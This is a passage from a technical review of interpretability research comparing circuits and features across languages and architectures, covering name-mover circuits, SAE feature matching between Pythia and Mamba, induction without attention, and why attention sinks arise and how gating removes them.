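3. Name mover heads attend to the name that remains and copy it to the output.

Zhang and colleagues looked for this circuit in GPT-2 small and in a Chinese-only model with the same architecture and number of parameters, a distilled version of CPM. They used path patching, which runs the model on the original sentence and an altered one, then replaces a head's output in the first run with its output from the second. If the score of the correct name falls, the head contributes to the answer.

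They found that both models carry out the same three steps with the same types of heads. The Chinese model was less accurate. It gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one in 84.5% of cases, compared with 99.5% for GPT-2. The correct name was its top prediction in 57.5% of cases, compared with 97.5% for GPT-2.

The circuits also differed in one component. GPT-2 has negative name mover heads, which lower the scores of names that the name movers favour. The Chinese model instead has a copy suppression head, which takes its information directly from the duplicate token heads and lowers the score of the repeated name. Although these heads get their information from different places, they may be more alike than their labels suggest. McDougall and colleagues showed in 2023 that one of GPT-2's negative name movers is a copy suppression head, which suppresses many kinds of repeated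 words.

It is unclear whether Chinese text caused even that difference. Two English models trained from different seeds might differ as much, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this. They also did not repeat the search on an unrelated task in the two models they studied. They were looking for types of heads already known from GPT-2, which made them more likely to notice similarities than a wholly different solution.

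The result is still strong evidence that this circuit doesn't depend on English words or spelling. But the data, the architecture and the objective can each explain it. Stories in both languages mention two people and then refer to one of them again, so both corpora contain the pattern the circuit uses. Both models are Transformers, which can retrieve a name from earlier in the text only through attention, and there may be few simple ways to arrange heads to do this. Both also predict the next token, which rewards finding the right name. Their objectives were close but may not have been identical, since distillation usually trains a small model to reproduce a larger one's probabilities.

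As with the month names, randomising the text could help to tell these explanations apart. If a Transformer still formed the circuit when trained on English text with every name drawn at random, the architecture would be the better explanation.

### Translating one model's space into another's

A different approach compares whole sets of word vectors. Suppose $x_i$ is an English model's vector for a word and $y_i$ a French model's vector for its translation. With $m$ such anchor pairs, a researcher can look for the rotation (or reflection) $Q$ that brings the two sets closest together:

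$$\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert Qx_i-y_i\rVert^2 .$$

A rotation cannot stretch or bend anything, so if one fitted to the anchor words also brings other words near their translations, the two models must have arranged those words in similar ways. The test must use words outside the anchor set because a rotation in 500 dimensions has 124,750 free parameters and can fit a small set of anchors very closely even if the models have little in common.

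*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports that a small set of anchor pairs is in principle enough to align strictly monolingual models after training. Its preliminary experiments also joined two models from Goldfish, a collection of small Transformers each trained on a single language. The combined system approached the performance of a model trained on both languages. The paper attributes the alignment to the structure of language and of the world it describes.

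That explanation is plausible for ordinary words, whose associations should be similar in both corpora. But the Goldfish models also share an architecture and an objective, so the alignment shows only that joint training is unnecessary. To attribute the alignment to the data alone, researchers would need to show that it disappears when the texts describe different worlds, or that it persists when one model has a different architecture and objective.

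### One network for two languages

Features shared across languages within a multilingual model are weaker evidence about what separately trained models learn, because using the same weights for both languages also causes sharing. Once a head has learned to find repeated names in English, the model can use it on Chinese text too, without learning a second head. Multilingual corpora also contain translations and mixed-language pages, which link the languages directly.

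Zhang and colleagues studied the name task in BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model. They counted how often each head made a large contribution across 50 examples in each language. The counts for English and Chinese had a correlation of 0.72. As a control, they compared the English name task with an English verb-tense task and found a correlation of 0.48. Some heads are therefore active in many tasks, but the heads used were more similar for the name task in two languages than for two different tasks in English.

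In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) found an even more specific overlap in Google's Gemma 2B. One head in the 13th layer encodes whether the subject is singular or plural along a single direction, and neurons in the later MLPs use it to select verb forms such as "has" or "have". They found this direction using English sentences, but when they added it to the head's output in Spanish sentences with a singular subject, the model switched to the plural verb. Subtracting it had the opposite effect. The model therefore uses the same feature in both languages.

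A head with the same role appears in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B. The models were trained separately, so the head counts as a shared feature by a functional test, but they come from the same developer and have similar designs and objectives.

A model can process two languages differently even though it uses the same weights for both. English verbs usually change form in the past tense, while Chinese verbs do not. Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs from the last few layers of Alibaba's Qwen2-0.5B and tested it on sentences that required the past tense. In English, the share of sentences where the model's top prediction was the correct verb fell from 58.1% to 17.7%. In Chinese, it fell only from 25.1% to 24.2%. The architecture, weights and loss were the same for both languages, so the difference must come from the languages themselves, including how much of each the model was trained on.

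A second language can also change how a model represents the first. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained on the same English documents but on different additional languages, eight in all. After aligning the models using common English words, the study tested them on other concepts and found that their English representations still differed. For all eight languages, the effect was larger in contextual states (the activations for a word in its surrounding text) than in token embeddings. It remained when the total amount of training was matched, so extra training steps alone do not explain it.

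The two 2026 results are compatible. Monolingual models have representations similar enough to align, and training one model on two languages together changes the representations further. So if two languages share a feature in a multilingual model, two monolingual models may not share it to the same extent.

### Impossible languages

Natural languages share so many properties that comparing them can't show which ones a feature depends on, so some researchers have trained models on languages that no human community would use. In an influential 2024 study, Kallini and colleagues created altered versions of an English corpus of about 100 million words and trained GPT-2 models on each from scratch. They shuffled the words of every sentence in some versions and reversed part of each sentence in others. In another group, they added a marker showing whether a verb was singular or plural and chose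 its position by counting. In "She walks to the old house", for example, the marker might come four words after the verb instead of directly after it.

The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions, and randomly shuffled text was the hardest to learn. Kallini and colleagues then took the models trained with displaced markers and copied activations between sentences with singular and plural subjects, to find where the models carried the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. Even with the unnatural counting rule, the models carried this information from the subject to the place where they had to predict the marker, much as the model trained with ordinary markers did. The model with ordinary markers developed the mechanism earlier in training.

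The mechanism for agreement thus persisted despite a change that made the grammar unlike any human language. It seems to depend on a predictable relation between the subject and a later token. Random shuffling removes far more structure, since a model cannot learn to use word order that carries no information.

Later work has challenged the claim about ease of learning. Hunter objected that Kallini and colleagues had not compared the counting rules with rules based on phrases, which linguists consider typical of human language. In 2025, Ziv, Lan and colleagues tested more languages and more alterations, and found that GPT-2 usually learned the impossible version as easily as the real one. These objections concern whether GPT-2 has a human-like preference for possible languages. They don't undermine the copying experiment, and if anything they strengthen the case that a Transformer will learn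 whatever regularities its text contains.

### Training on brackets

Strings in a formal language don't describe the world and contain no ordinary words, such as names or seasonal words. A common example is balanced brackets, as in "( [ ] )", where a model has to remember which brackets are still open. As in natural language, a token can depend on another one far away.

In 2025, Hu, Petty and colleagues trained Transformers briefly on formal languages made of brackets before training them on English. After training on the best of these languages, a model with a billion parameters needed 33% less text to reach a given loss. The attention heads that formed during the bracket training remained important for the model's performance on tests of English grammar. Some attention heads used for grammar can therefore develop without any natural text, although the later English training could have adapted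 them. Features such as the circle of months cannot be learned from brackets.

Similarity scores on synthetic data need particular care. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* found moderate CKA between different architectures even on tasks where every model performed near chance. The models could not have shared a successful solution, so the score may have reflected a common shortcut or, as with untrained networks, similarities between the inputs. Tests that interfere with a model's components, like those of Hu and colleagues and Kallini and colleagues, avoid this problem.

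### Bursty text and learning from the prompt

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. A model that reads "blick: animal, dax: tool, blick:" can answer "animal" even if "blick" did not appear in its training data. Many large language models can do this, and one explanation is that ordinary text is bursty. A name such as "Susan" is rare overall, but once it appears in a story, it tends to appear again soon. A model can then lower its loss by looking back at the earlier mentions.

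In 2022, Chan and colleagues trained Transformers on handwritten characters instead of words. Each sequence contained eight images with labels, followed by an image whose label the model had to predict. In bursty sequences, the final character had already appeared several times with its label, so the model could copy the answer. In the other sequences, the model had to remember the label from earlier training. The researchers then tested the models on new characters with newly assigned labels, which the models could predict only through in-context learning.

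When the data had little burstiness, the models memorised the labels and failed this test, but with more burstiness they learned to use the examples in the context. To learn this, they also needed a large number of different characters, presumably because a few are easy to memorise. When the frequencies of the characters followed a pattern like Zipf's law, the models remembered labels for common characters and used the context for new ones. The architecture and loss stayed the same throughout, so in this setting the distribution of the data determined whether the mechanism appeared.

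Singh and colleagues found in 2023 that, with much longer training on similar data, in-context learning could emerge and then fade. The loss kept falling as it faded, and the models came to rely on labels stored in their weights. Two models trained on the same bursty data could therefore differ in this ability because one had trained for longer.

Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that in-context learning from natural text depends most on parallel structures, which are pairs of phrases in the same passage that follow a similar template, such as two sentences that each give a country and its capital. Removing these structures from the training data reduced the accuracy of in-context learning by 51%, compared with 2% for removing random material. The drop remained when they left out simple repetitions of the same words, so burstiness in the narrow sense of recurring words is only part of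 the explanation.

Chan and colleagues found that recurrent networks trained on the same bursty sequences did not develop in-context learning, and concluded that the ability needed both the right data and a Transformer. Lee and colleagues later tested a wider range of architectures and training conditions, and found that recurrent networks can learn in context too. The earlier failure may therefore have come more from the particular networks and training settings than from a general limit of recurrence.

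## Transformers, state-space models and recurrent networks trained on the same text

A recurrent network that learns the same task as a Transformer may still represent it differently. To compare their representations, researchers need models with different architectures but the same training text and tokenizer. Pythia-160M, a Transformer, and Mamba-130M, a state-space model, nearly meet these conditions. Both learned to predict the next token on the Pile, and both represent each token with 768 numbers. Mamba-130M has 24 layers and Pythia-160M has 12, because each Mamba layer is a single block that replaces both attention and the MLP.

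### Matching features between Pythia and Mamba

Wang and colleagues trained an SAE on the residual stream after every layer of both models, then used the best-correlation score described earlier to match each Pythia feature with a feature from any layer of Mamba. The average score was 0.681, compared with 0.725 when they searched for the same features in a second Pythia with a different seed and 0.806 when they searched in a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia. Random SAEs of the same size and sparsity almost never averaged above 0.196.

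The 2024 preprint gave 0.74, 0.76 and 0.81, which came from a different collection of text, OpenWebText. The published version reports several such variations:

| Setting | Pythia and Mamba | Pythia and second Pythia | Two sets of SAEs | Gap between first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment (SlimPajama text) | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 | 0.044 |
| OpenWebText | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Computer code | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 | 0.037 |
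| SAEs with twice as many features | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 | 0.032 |
| TopK SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 | 0.037 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 | 0.055 |

Wang and colleagues interpret the gap as the added effect of architecture, because Mamba differs from the original Pythia in architecture as well as in everything that a new seed changes. In the main experiment, more than 60% of the features had a score in Mamba within 0.05 of their score in the second Pythia. On this reading, replacing attention with a state-space layer matters less than changing the seed, which lowers the score by 0.081, and much less than retraining the SAEs, which lowers it from 1 to 0.806.

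### Why the gap does not isolate architecture

Correlations are not additive, so these differences cannot be read as shares of a total. If a feature is already missing from the second Pythia, its score is low, and changing the architecture can hardly lower it further. An average gap of 0.044 could also mean that every feature loses 0.044, or that a tenth of them lose 0.44 and the rest lose nothing. The actual distribution is between these extremes, with 90% of features changing by between $-0.23$ and $+0.07$.

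The search also favoured Mamba, which has twice as many layers as Pythia. Each Pythia feature had 589,824 possible matches in Mamba's SAEs and 294,912 in the second Pythia's, and the best match from a larger set tends to be better. This makes Mamba look more similar to Pythia than an equal search would, though probably only modestly, because neighbouring layers contain many near-copies of the same feature.

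The gap reverses when the search runs from Mamba to Pythia. Mamba's features matched features in Pythia with an average correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.71 for matches from the second Pythia to the first. Wang and colleagues attribute this to more of Mamba's layers containing simple features, which are easier to match, so the higher average may not mean that changing the architecture makes models more alike. They do not report a comparison between two Mambas, which would be the right baseline for this direction.

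They also tested RWKV-169M, a recurrent network that, like a Transformer, can process many tokens in parallel during training. Pythia's features had an average best correlation of 0.61 with RWKV's, which is 0.115 below the score for the second Pythia. The average from RWKV's features to Pythia's was 0.49. This suggests a much larger effect of architecture, but Wang and colleagues warn in the preprint that the training of the SAEs may be responsible. We can't tell whether it is without a second RWKV for comparison.

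The baseline for the largest models is also a problem, because the comparison model for Pythia-2.8B appears to be an earlier release of the same model. If the two releases share their starting weights or data order, they may be more alike than two models trained with different seeds, which would exaggerate the gap of 0.055.

### Simple features, complex features and depth

More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Most of these, like other near-perfect matches, respond to single tokens. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate the complexity of features. A feature that responds to one token, such as an opening bracket, would score 1, and one that responds to a structure, such as return statements in code, would score 4. Simpler features matched better, both between seeds and between architectures. The ratings are rough, since they accounted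 for only 29% of the variation in human ratings of 64 features.

Single-token features are weak evidence of what the two architectures have learned, because SAEs also find them in randomised Transformers. The random SAEs do not control for this, which would require SAEs trained on the activations of an untrained Pythia and an untrained Mamba.

Complex features are more informative but harder to compare. In one pair with a correlation below 0.4, both features respond to the titles of books and other works, but with different strengths on different examples. Because of such cases, Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature that belongs to only one architecture, and their method could not have shown convincingly that one exists.

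One solution is to ignore activation strength. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) divides the number of tokens on which both features are active by the number on which at least one is. Two features that respond to the same titles with different strengths would then match perfectly.

Matched features also tend to lie at similar relative depths. The best match for a feature in Pythia's fourth layer is usually near Mamba's eighth layer. Comparisons without SAEs support this. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) found that Transformers and state-space models with the same tokenizer differ in their overall geometry, but at corresponding depths, tokens have largely the same nearest neighbours in both.

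The agreement between architectures may weaken near the output. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) compared Mamba with four Transformers (Pythia, SmolLM2, OLMo and Qwen). Three-quarters of the way through the network, pairs that included Mamba shared almost as many nearest neighbours as pairs of Transformers. At the final layer, the average overlap in nearest neighbours was 0.230 for pairs with Mamba and 0.388 for pairs of Transformers on one set of inputs, and 0.306 and 0.474 on another. All four pairs with Mamba scored below all six pairs of Transformers.

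Pythia, SmolLM2 and OLMo rearrange their representations substantially in the last layer, and in similar ways, while Mamba changes little. This cannot fully explain why Mamba matches the Transformers less well in late layers, because Qwen changes even less than Mamba and still matches the other Transformers better. The gap suggests that architecture has an effect, but the comparison is not a controlled test because the models were trained on different data.

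### Induction without attention

Comparing circuits can show whether two architectures also compute in the same way. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter smiled" and later mentions "Harry" again. A model can predict "Potter" by finding what followed "Harry" the first time, a computation called induction.

In Transformers, the induction heads described earlier usually do this with help from a previous-token head in an earlier layer. That head copies information about "Harry" to the position of "Potter", which lets the induction head find "Potter" when "Harry" appears again.

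Mamba moves information between tokens with a short convolution and a state, rather than with attention heads. In each layer, the convolution blends the current token's vector with those of the three tokens before it, and the state carries information over longer distances. Wang and colleagues used path patching to find which parts perform induction. In the altered sequences, a different token replaced either "Potter" or the first "Harry", and they measured how far the score for "Potter" fell. They repeated this at five distances between the two occurrences of "Harry", from 8 to 128 tokens, with 128 random sequences for each condition.

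1. Replacing the state in layer 17 just before the second "Harry" lowered the score by 8.1 to 10.2 points. The next most important layer, layer 20, never lowered it by more than about 2 in the same test, though layer 12 had a similar effect at the longer distances.
2. Replacing the input to that state at "smiled", the token after "Potter", lowered the score by 9.1 to 16.8. Replacing it at "Potter" itself had almost no effect.
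3. The input at "smiled" depends on the convolution. Replacing what the convolution received from either "Harry" or "Potter" lowered the score by at least 8.

Mamba stores the pair "Harry Potter" in its state one word late, when it reads "smiled", and retrieves "Potter" when "Harry" returns. Wang and colleagues call this delay "off-by-one". The convolution is wide enough to avoid it, because its window already contains both names when the model reaches "Potter". The researchers found the same delay in the task of choosing between two people's names, and they do not know why it happens.

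Wang and colleagues conclude that both architectures implement the same induction algorithm. This describes the overall procedure reasonably well, since both models join neighbouring tokens and look up the pair later, but they use different components and route the information differently. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they judged the similarity qualitatively. They also traced induction in only one Mamba model, so we don't know whether a model trained with another seed would use the same layer or show the same delay.

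Other experiments give stronger evidence that architecture affects this circuit, because they change parts of the network but keep the task the same. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) trained several architectures on associative recall, in which a model sees key-value pairs and must return the value for a given key. The Transformers solved the task by induction. Mamba nearly solved it, also by induction, but relied on its short convolutions rather than its state-space component. On a related task with hierarchical structure, Mamba without the convolutions could learn a form of induction more like attention.

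The width of the convolution can also limit what a model learns. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) used a task that required Mamba-2 to combine tokens 16 places apart. Even with a second layer, the model performed poorly until its convolution covered 17 tokens. After that, performance depended mainly on the size of the state. Both studies used synthetic tasks, where performance can depend mostly on one mechanism, so the same changes might have smaller effects on a model trained on ordinary text.

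### Similar predictions during training

Most comparisons of architectures use public models, whose training differs in many details. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, controlled more of these details. They trained 18 models of 130 to 169 million parameters, with six seeds each for the Pythia, Mamba and RWKV architectures. All the models used the same tokenizer, and those with the same seed were trained on the same text at each step. They trained each model on about 2 billion tokens and saved 73 checkpoints of it. Together with checkpoints of existing Transformers of up to 12 billion parameters, the study covered 1,418 checkpoints.

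Michaelov and colleagues recorded the probability that each model gave to words in sentences absent from the training data. They then tried to predict the logarithm of this probability from three simple quantities:

$$\log p(w)\approx \beta_0+\beta_1\log p_1(w)+\beta_2\log p_5(w)+\beta_3\,s(w).$$

Here $p_1$ is the word's frequency, $p_5$ is its probability given the four preceding words (estimated from counts), and $s$ measures how similar its meaning is to that of the preceding text. The $\beta$ values are weights fitted separately to each saved model.

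In all three architectures, the models' predictions first came to resemble word frequencies and then moved towards the probabilities of longer word sequences. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities from any two of the 18 models had a correlation of at least 0.93, whether or not the models shared an architecture.

The three quantities explained 86% to 98% of the variation in log-probabilities, depending on the model, when the influence of word frequency peaked early in training. At that point, the models had learned little more than which words are common. The share explained fell afterwards but stayed above about 50%, even for the largest models.

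These results concern the models' outputs rather than their features. Any competent model of English will give "the" a higher probability than a rare name, so two models' probabilities could correlate highly across words even if the models handle the harder cases differently.

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word may be the largest influence on these phases, and perhaps the decisive one. The consistency across three architectures supports the weaker claim that neither attention nor a state-space layer is necessary for the phases. Because every model had the same objective, the comparison cannot show that the objective is responsible.

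### Studies that credit architecture or model family

An August 2026 study by Cárdenas Piepereit, *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, concluded the opposite, that architectural family predicted similarity better than developer or data source. It compared three models that read left to right (Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B) with FLAN-T5-base, whose encoder uses context on both sides of a word. At middle layers, CKA was 0.16 to 0.42 among the left-to-right models, and 0.08 to 0.10 when Qwen2 or Mistral was paired with FLAN-T5.

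In a second test, Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to translate one model's activations into another's. On held-out questions, the translated activations were closest to the correct one of 20 candidates 45 to 50% of the time for the left-to-right pairs. From Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, the figure was 5%, which is chance.

The study is too small and too confounded to support a general claim about architecture. The similarity scores come from 24 pairs of concepts and four models, and only one model, FLAN-T5, represents the second family. FLAN-T5 also had a different pretraining objective, so the contrast could equally reflect the objective. All four models come from different developers, so the study cannot measure a developer effect.

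The result also depends on the measure. The nearest-neighbour score did not separate the two families, and Cárdenas Piepereit limits the claim to CKA. But CKA for Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 was above 0.8 before training and below 0.02 after it, and the second figure conflicts with the range of 0.08 to 0.10 that the paper gives elsewhere for the same pair. Independent replication is especially important because the work had a single author, who disclosed that AI agents wrote and ran the code, did the analysis and drafted the text.

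In *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues compared 43 models from 10 families, including Mamba, Mamba-2 and RWKV-7. They used 7,700 sentences with controlled grammar and 12 known linguistic properties, such as the type of relative clause. For each layer, they measured how much a difference in each property contributed to the distance between sentences. Models that gave the properties similar importance tended to belong to the same family or to have been released around the same time. Whether a model was a Transformer, a state-space model or a recurrent network explained little beyond that.

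This result is evidence against a large effect of architecture class, but it isn't decisive. Only two of the ten families are state-space models and only one is recurrent. Because a model's family determines its class, any effect of class could appear as an effect of family. Family and release date also reflect many changes in data and training that Jalouzot and colleagues did not hold fixed.

### How different the architectures are

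If these architectures are variations on one design, their shared features are weaker evidence that architecture does not matter. Mamba's update, described earlier, can be written as a sum over all the tokens so far. Starting from an empty state,

$$h_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t} a(c_t)\circ a(c_{t-1})\circ\cdots\circ a(c_{s+1})\circ b(c_s).$$

Each earlier token $s$ contributes $b(c_s)$, multiplied by the factors for every later token. If every factor were 0.9, a token ten places back would keep about 35% of its original strength. The layer then reads the state using weights that depend on the current token.

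Like Mamba, attention adds up information from earlier tokens, with weights that depend on the current one. The main difference is that attention can access every earlier token directly, while Mamba relies on a fixed-size state.

Pythia, Mamba and RWKV are even more similar in the rest of their design. All three use residual connections, process tokens through a stack of layers and learn by gradient descent on the next-token loss. These shared parts may matter more than the differences, at least for number features, since adding residual connections to an LSTM made last digits partly readable. Comparing Pythia with Mamba cannot show the effect of anything they share.

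A stronger test would change these parts one at a time. Researchers could train Transformers with and without residual connections, Mamba models with convolutions of different widths, and Transformers with an added convolution. For example, if the convolution causes the off-by-one delay, the delay might also appear in Transformers with a convolution. The comparisons should include both models with equal loss and models trained on equal amounts of text.

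The test also needs several seeds of every architecture. Let $\bar\rho_{PP}$ be the average feature correlation between different Pythia seeds, $\bar\rho_{MM}$ the average between Mamba seeds, and $\bar\rho_{PM}$ the average between a Pythia and a Mamba, with all three averaged over both directions of search. A fairer estimate of the gap is then

$$\tfrac12\left(\bar\rho_{PP}+\bar\rho_{MM}\right)-\bar\rho_{PM}.$$

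Each search should cover the same number of candidate features. The 18 models that Michaelov and colleagues released would allow this comparison, since they form 45 pairs with the same architecture and 108 with different ones. Researchers would only have to train SAEs on them, although the models may lack many complex features because they were trained on only 2 billion tokens. Repeating the comparison on a second corpus would show whether the effect of architecture depends on the text.

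## Attention sinks: a shared feature that depends on the attention formula

Most of Pythia's features have a close match in Mamba, which has no attention, but one pattern common among Transformers seems to depend on attention itself. In most large language models, many attention heads put much of their weight on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Xiao and colleagues named this pattern the attention sink in 2023.

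Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured sinks with a simple average. If $A_{i,1}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to the first token, a head's score on a text of $T$ tokens is

$$\alpha_1=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}A_{i,1}.$$

The test used texts of 64 tokens and counted a head as having a sink if its score exceeded 0.3. A head that spread its weight equally would score about 0.07. In GPT-2 XL, 77% of heads had a sink, as did 92% in Llama 2 7B, 97% in Mistral 7B and 99% in Llama 3 8B. With random tokens as input, the figures were still 70 to 91%.

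Models learn their sinks during training. In the small models that Gu and colleagues trained, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Trained models can depend heavily on their sinks. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2025) reports that blocking attention to a single sink token in Llama-3.1-8B cut its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 85% to 2%.

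### Why softmax produces spare weight

For each position, a head computes a query from the current token, and a key and a value from every token it can see. The inner product of the query and a key gives that token a score $s_j$. Softmax turns the scores into weights,

$$w_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},$$

and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. The weights are positive and sum to one, so a head cannot give every token a low weight.

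Suppose a head looks for an earlier mention of a name, and a text of three tokens contains none. Each token scores $-6$. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so each token gets a third of the weight, just as if all three had scored $+6$. If the values are 0, 6 and 3 (single numbers, for simplicity), the head outputs 3 although it has found nothing. There are two ways to avoid this:

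| Attention formula | Scores | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | −6, −6, −6 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 3.00 |
| Softmax with a sink on the first token | 0, −6, −6 | 0.995, 0.0025, 0.0025 | 0.02 |
| Sigmoid without normalisation | −6, −6, −6 | 0.0025, 0.0025, 0.0025 | 0.02 |

With a sink, the first token gets nearly all the weight but contributes nothing, because its value is zero. If the second token did match and scored 6, it would take 99.8% of the weight from the sink. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, converts each score to a weight separately, so all the weights can be small at once and the head doesn't need a sink.

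A sink therefore works like a switch. Let $b$ be its score and $Z$ the sum of $e^{s_j}$ over the other tokens. The weight of any other token is then

$$\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b}+Z}=\frac{e^{s_j}}{Z}\cdot\sigma(\log Z-b),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The first factor is ordinary softmax without the sink, and the second is a gate that closes when no other token scores well. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves this identity for a learned sink term added to softmax.

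### The very large activations

In many models, the sink token also has massive activations, a few coordinates of its vector that are far larger than the rest. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how they arise and help to create sinks in Llama and Qwen models:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention layer applies the same linear map to it in every text. This moves its vector towards a particular direction.
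2. An early MLP strongly amplifies vectors that point in this direction, and writes huge values into a few coordinates. The residual stream carries them forward until a late layer cancels them.
3. Before each attention layer, normalisation divides the vector by its overall size. The huge values dominate, so the result is almost the same whatever the token was.
4. The token's key is therefore nearly constant, and a head can learn queries that match it.

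In the seven models tested, at least 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first in the input. The exceptions were mainly rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training.

### Changing the attention formula

Gu and colleagues tested the softmax explanation by training Llama-style models with about 60 million non-embedding parameters on 5 billion tokens of the Pile. They changed one setting at a time, then repeated the main comparison in models with 1 billion parameters. For formulas whose attention weights do not sum to one, they rescaled the weights before measuring sinks.

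| Attention formula | Parameters | Heads with a sink (%) | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 60 million | 18.2 | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, normalised to sum to one | 60 million | 30.2 | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid, not normalised | 60 million | 0.4 | 3.70 |
| Another positive function (ELU plus one), not normalised | 60 million | 0.8 | 3.69 |
| Softmax | 1 billion | 45.1 | 3.07 |
| Sigmoid, not normalised | 1 billion | 2.5 | 3.10 |

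The two small sigmoid models provide the cleanest evidence, because they differ only in normalisation and reach similar losses. Sinks also stayed below 1% when Gu and colleagues varied the learning rate and weight decay of the unnormalised model. The comparison at 1 billion parameters had no normalised sigmoid model, so it changes both the function and the normalisation.

Another experiment supports the idea that heads need a place for spare attention weight. Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key with a value fixed at zero. With this change, 73% of heads had a sink on the extra key and none had one on the first token. When they fixed the extra value at a large vector instead, the sink moved back to the first token. The spare weight evidently has to go where it adds little to the output.

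Other replacements for softmax have similar effects. *Softpick* (2025) used a rectified softmax in models with 340 million and 1.8 billion parameters, and reports no sinks and no massive activations, except for large values in the last layer. Kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the outliers are, fell from 33,510 to 340 in the smaller model. These experiments extend the finding to models with nearly 2 billion parameters, but don't show that unnormalised attention would remove sinks in much larger ones.

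It is also unclear whether removing normalisation makes a model worse. The losses in Gu and colleagues' experiments barely changed, but *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that removing normalisation harms performance or stability, and recommends gates instead.

### Keeping softmax but adding a gate

If heads use sinks to switch themselves off, a separate switch should make sinks unnecessary, even when the attention weights still sum to one. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added such a switch by multiplying each head's output by a sigmoid gate computed from the current token. In a model with 15 billion parameters (2.54 billion active per token) trained on 400 billion tokens, the gate reduced the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average largest activation from 1,053 to 94. The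 gated model also predicted text slightly better.

The result depended on the type of gate. The first token still received 30.1% of attention when all heads shared the same gate values, and 36.4% when the gate did not depend on the input. With a gate that could close only halfway, it received 45.1%, almost as much as with no gate. These results fit the explanation well, since each head needs to switch off at different moments, and a gate that never fully closes cannot replace a sink.

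Sun and colleagues confirmed the effect in a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model trained on 100 billion tokens. They used Gu and colleagues' sink measure and also varied other parts of the design and training. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Change to the 7-billion-parameter model | Heads with a sink (%) | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 3,818 | 10.1 |
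| Gate for each head, computed from the current representation | 6.4 | 186 | 10.1 |
| Gate for each head, independent of the input | 41.3 | 1,884 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 44.7 | 520 | 9.8 |
| Heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 4.1 | 291 | 11.3 |
| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0 | 38,470 | 10.1 |
| A quarter of the learning rate | 18.6 | 1,447 | 11.8 |
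| No weight decay | 33.8 | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| Twice as much training text | 63.3 | 1,848 | 9.5 |

Sinks and massive activations can occur separately. Extra normalisation greatly reduced the activations but hardly affected the sinks. Computing the loss only at later positions cut the sinks by more than two-thirds and made the activations ten times larger. Massive activations are therefore one way for a model to make its first token stand out, and the softmax argument explains only why a token that stands out would be useful to the model.

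Softmax's normalised weights are not sufficient for widespread sinks, because adding a suitable gate nearly removes the sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that the evidence from Qiu and colleagues covers only models of up to 15 billion parameters and texts of up to 128,000 tokens, so larger models with longer contexts may behave differently.

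### The effects of data, loss and optimizer

The experiment with later positions shows that softmax without a gate is not sufficient either. Sun and colleagues suggest that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby words by taking weight away from distant ones, and that models learn this mainly from predictions with little preceding text. The experiment changes only which predictions count towards the loss, and the model still reads the early tokens. It is therefore as much a change to the objective as to the training context length, which is how Sun and colleagues describe it.

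Optimizer settings also affect how many heads have sinks, and not only by making models worse. Gu and colleagues' standard small model had sinks in 18.2% of heads and a loss of 3.73. Training with a quarter of the learning rate for four times as many steps lowered the loss to 3.67, but only 6.3% of heads had sinks. Raising the standard model's weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share of heads with sinks to 41.1%, with a slightly worse loss.

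The amount of text also had a large effect. When Gu and colleagues kept the number of training steps the same but used only 50 or 100 million tokens, fewer than 1% of heads developed a sink. These models also began to overfit early. Gu and colleagues attribute the missing sinks to the shortage of data rather than the overfitting, but the two are hard to separate in this experiment.

The data can also determine where the sink forms. When Gu and colleagues put the same token in second or third place in every training sequence, about 69% of heads had a sink at that position and none had one on the first token. Replacing the first token of each sequence with a random one raised the sink rate to 27.0%, so a consistent position evidently matters more for the sink than a meaningful word.

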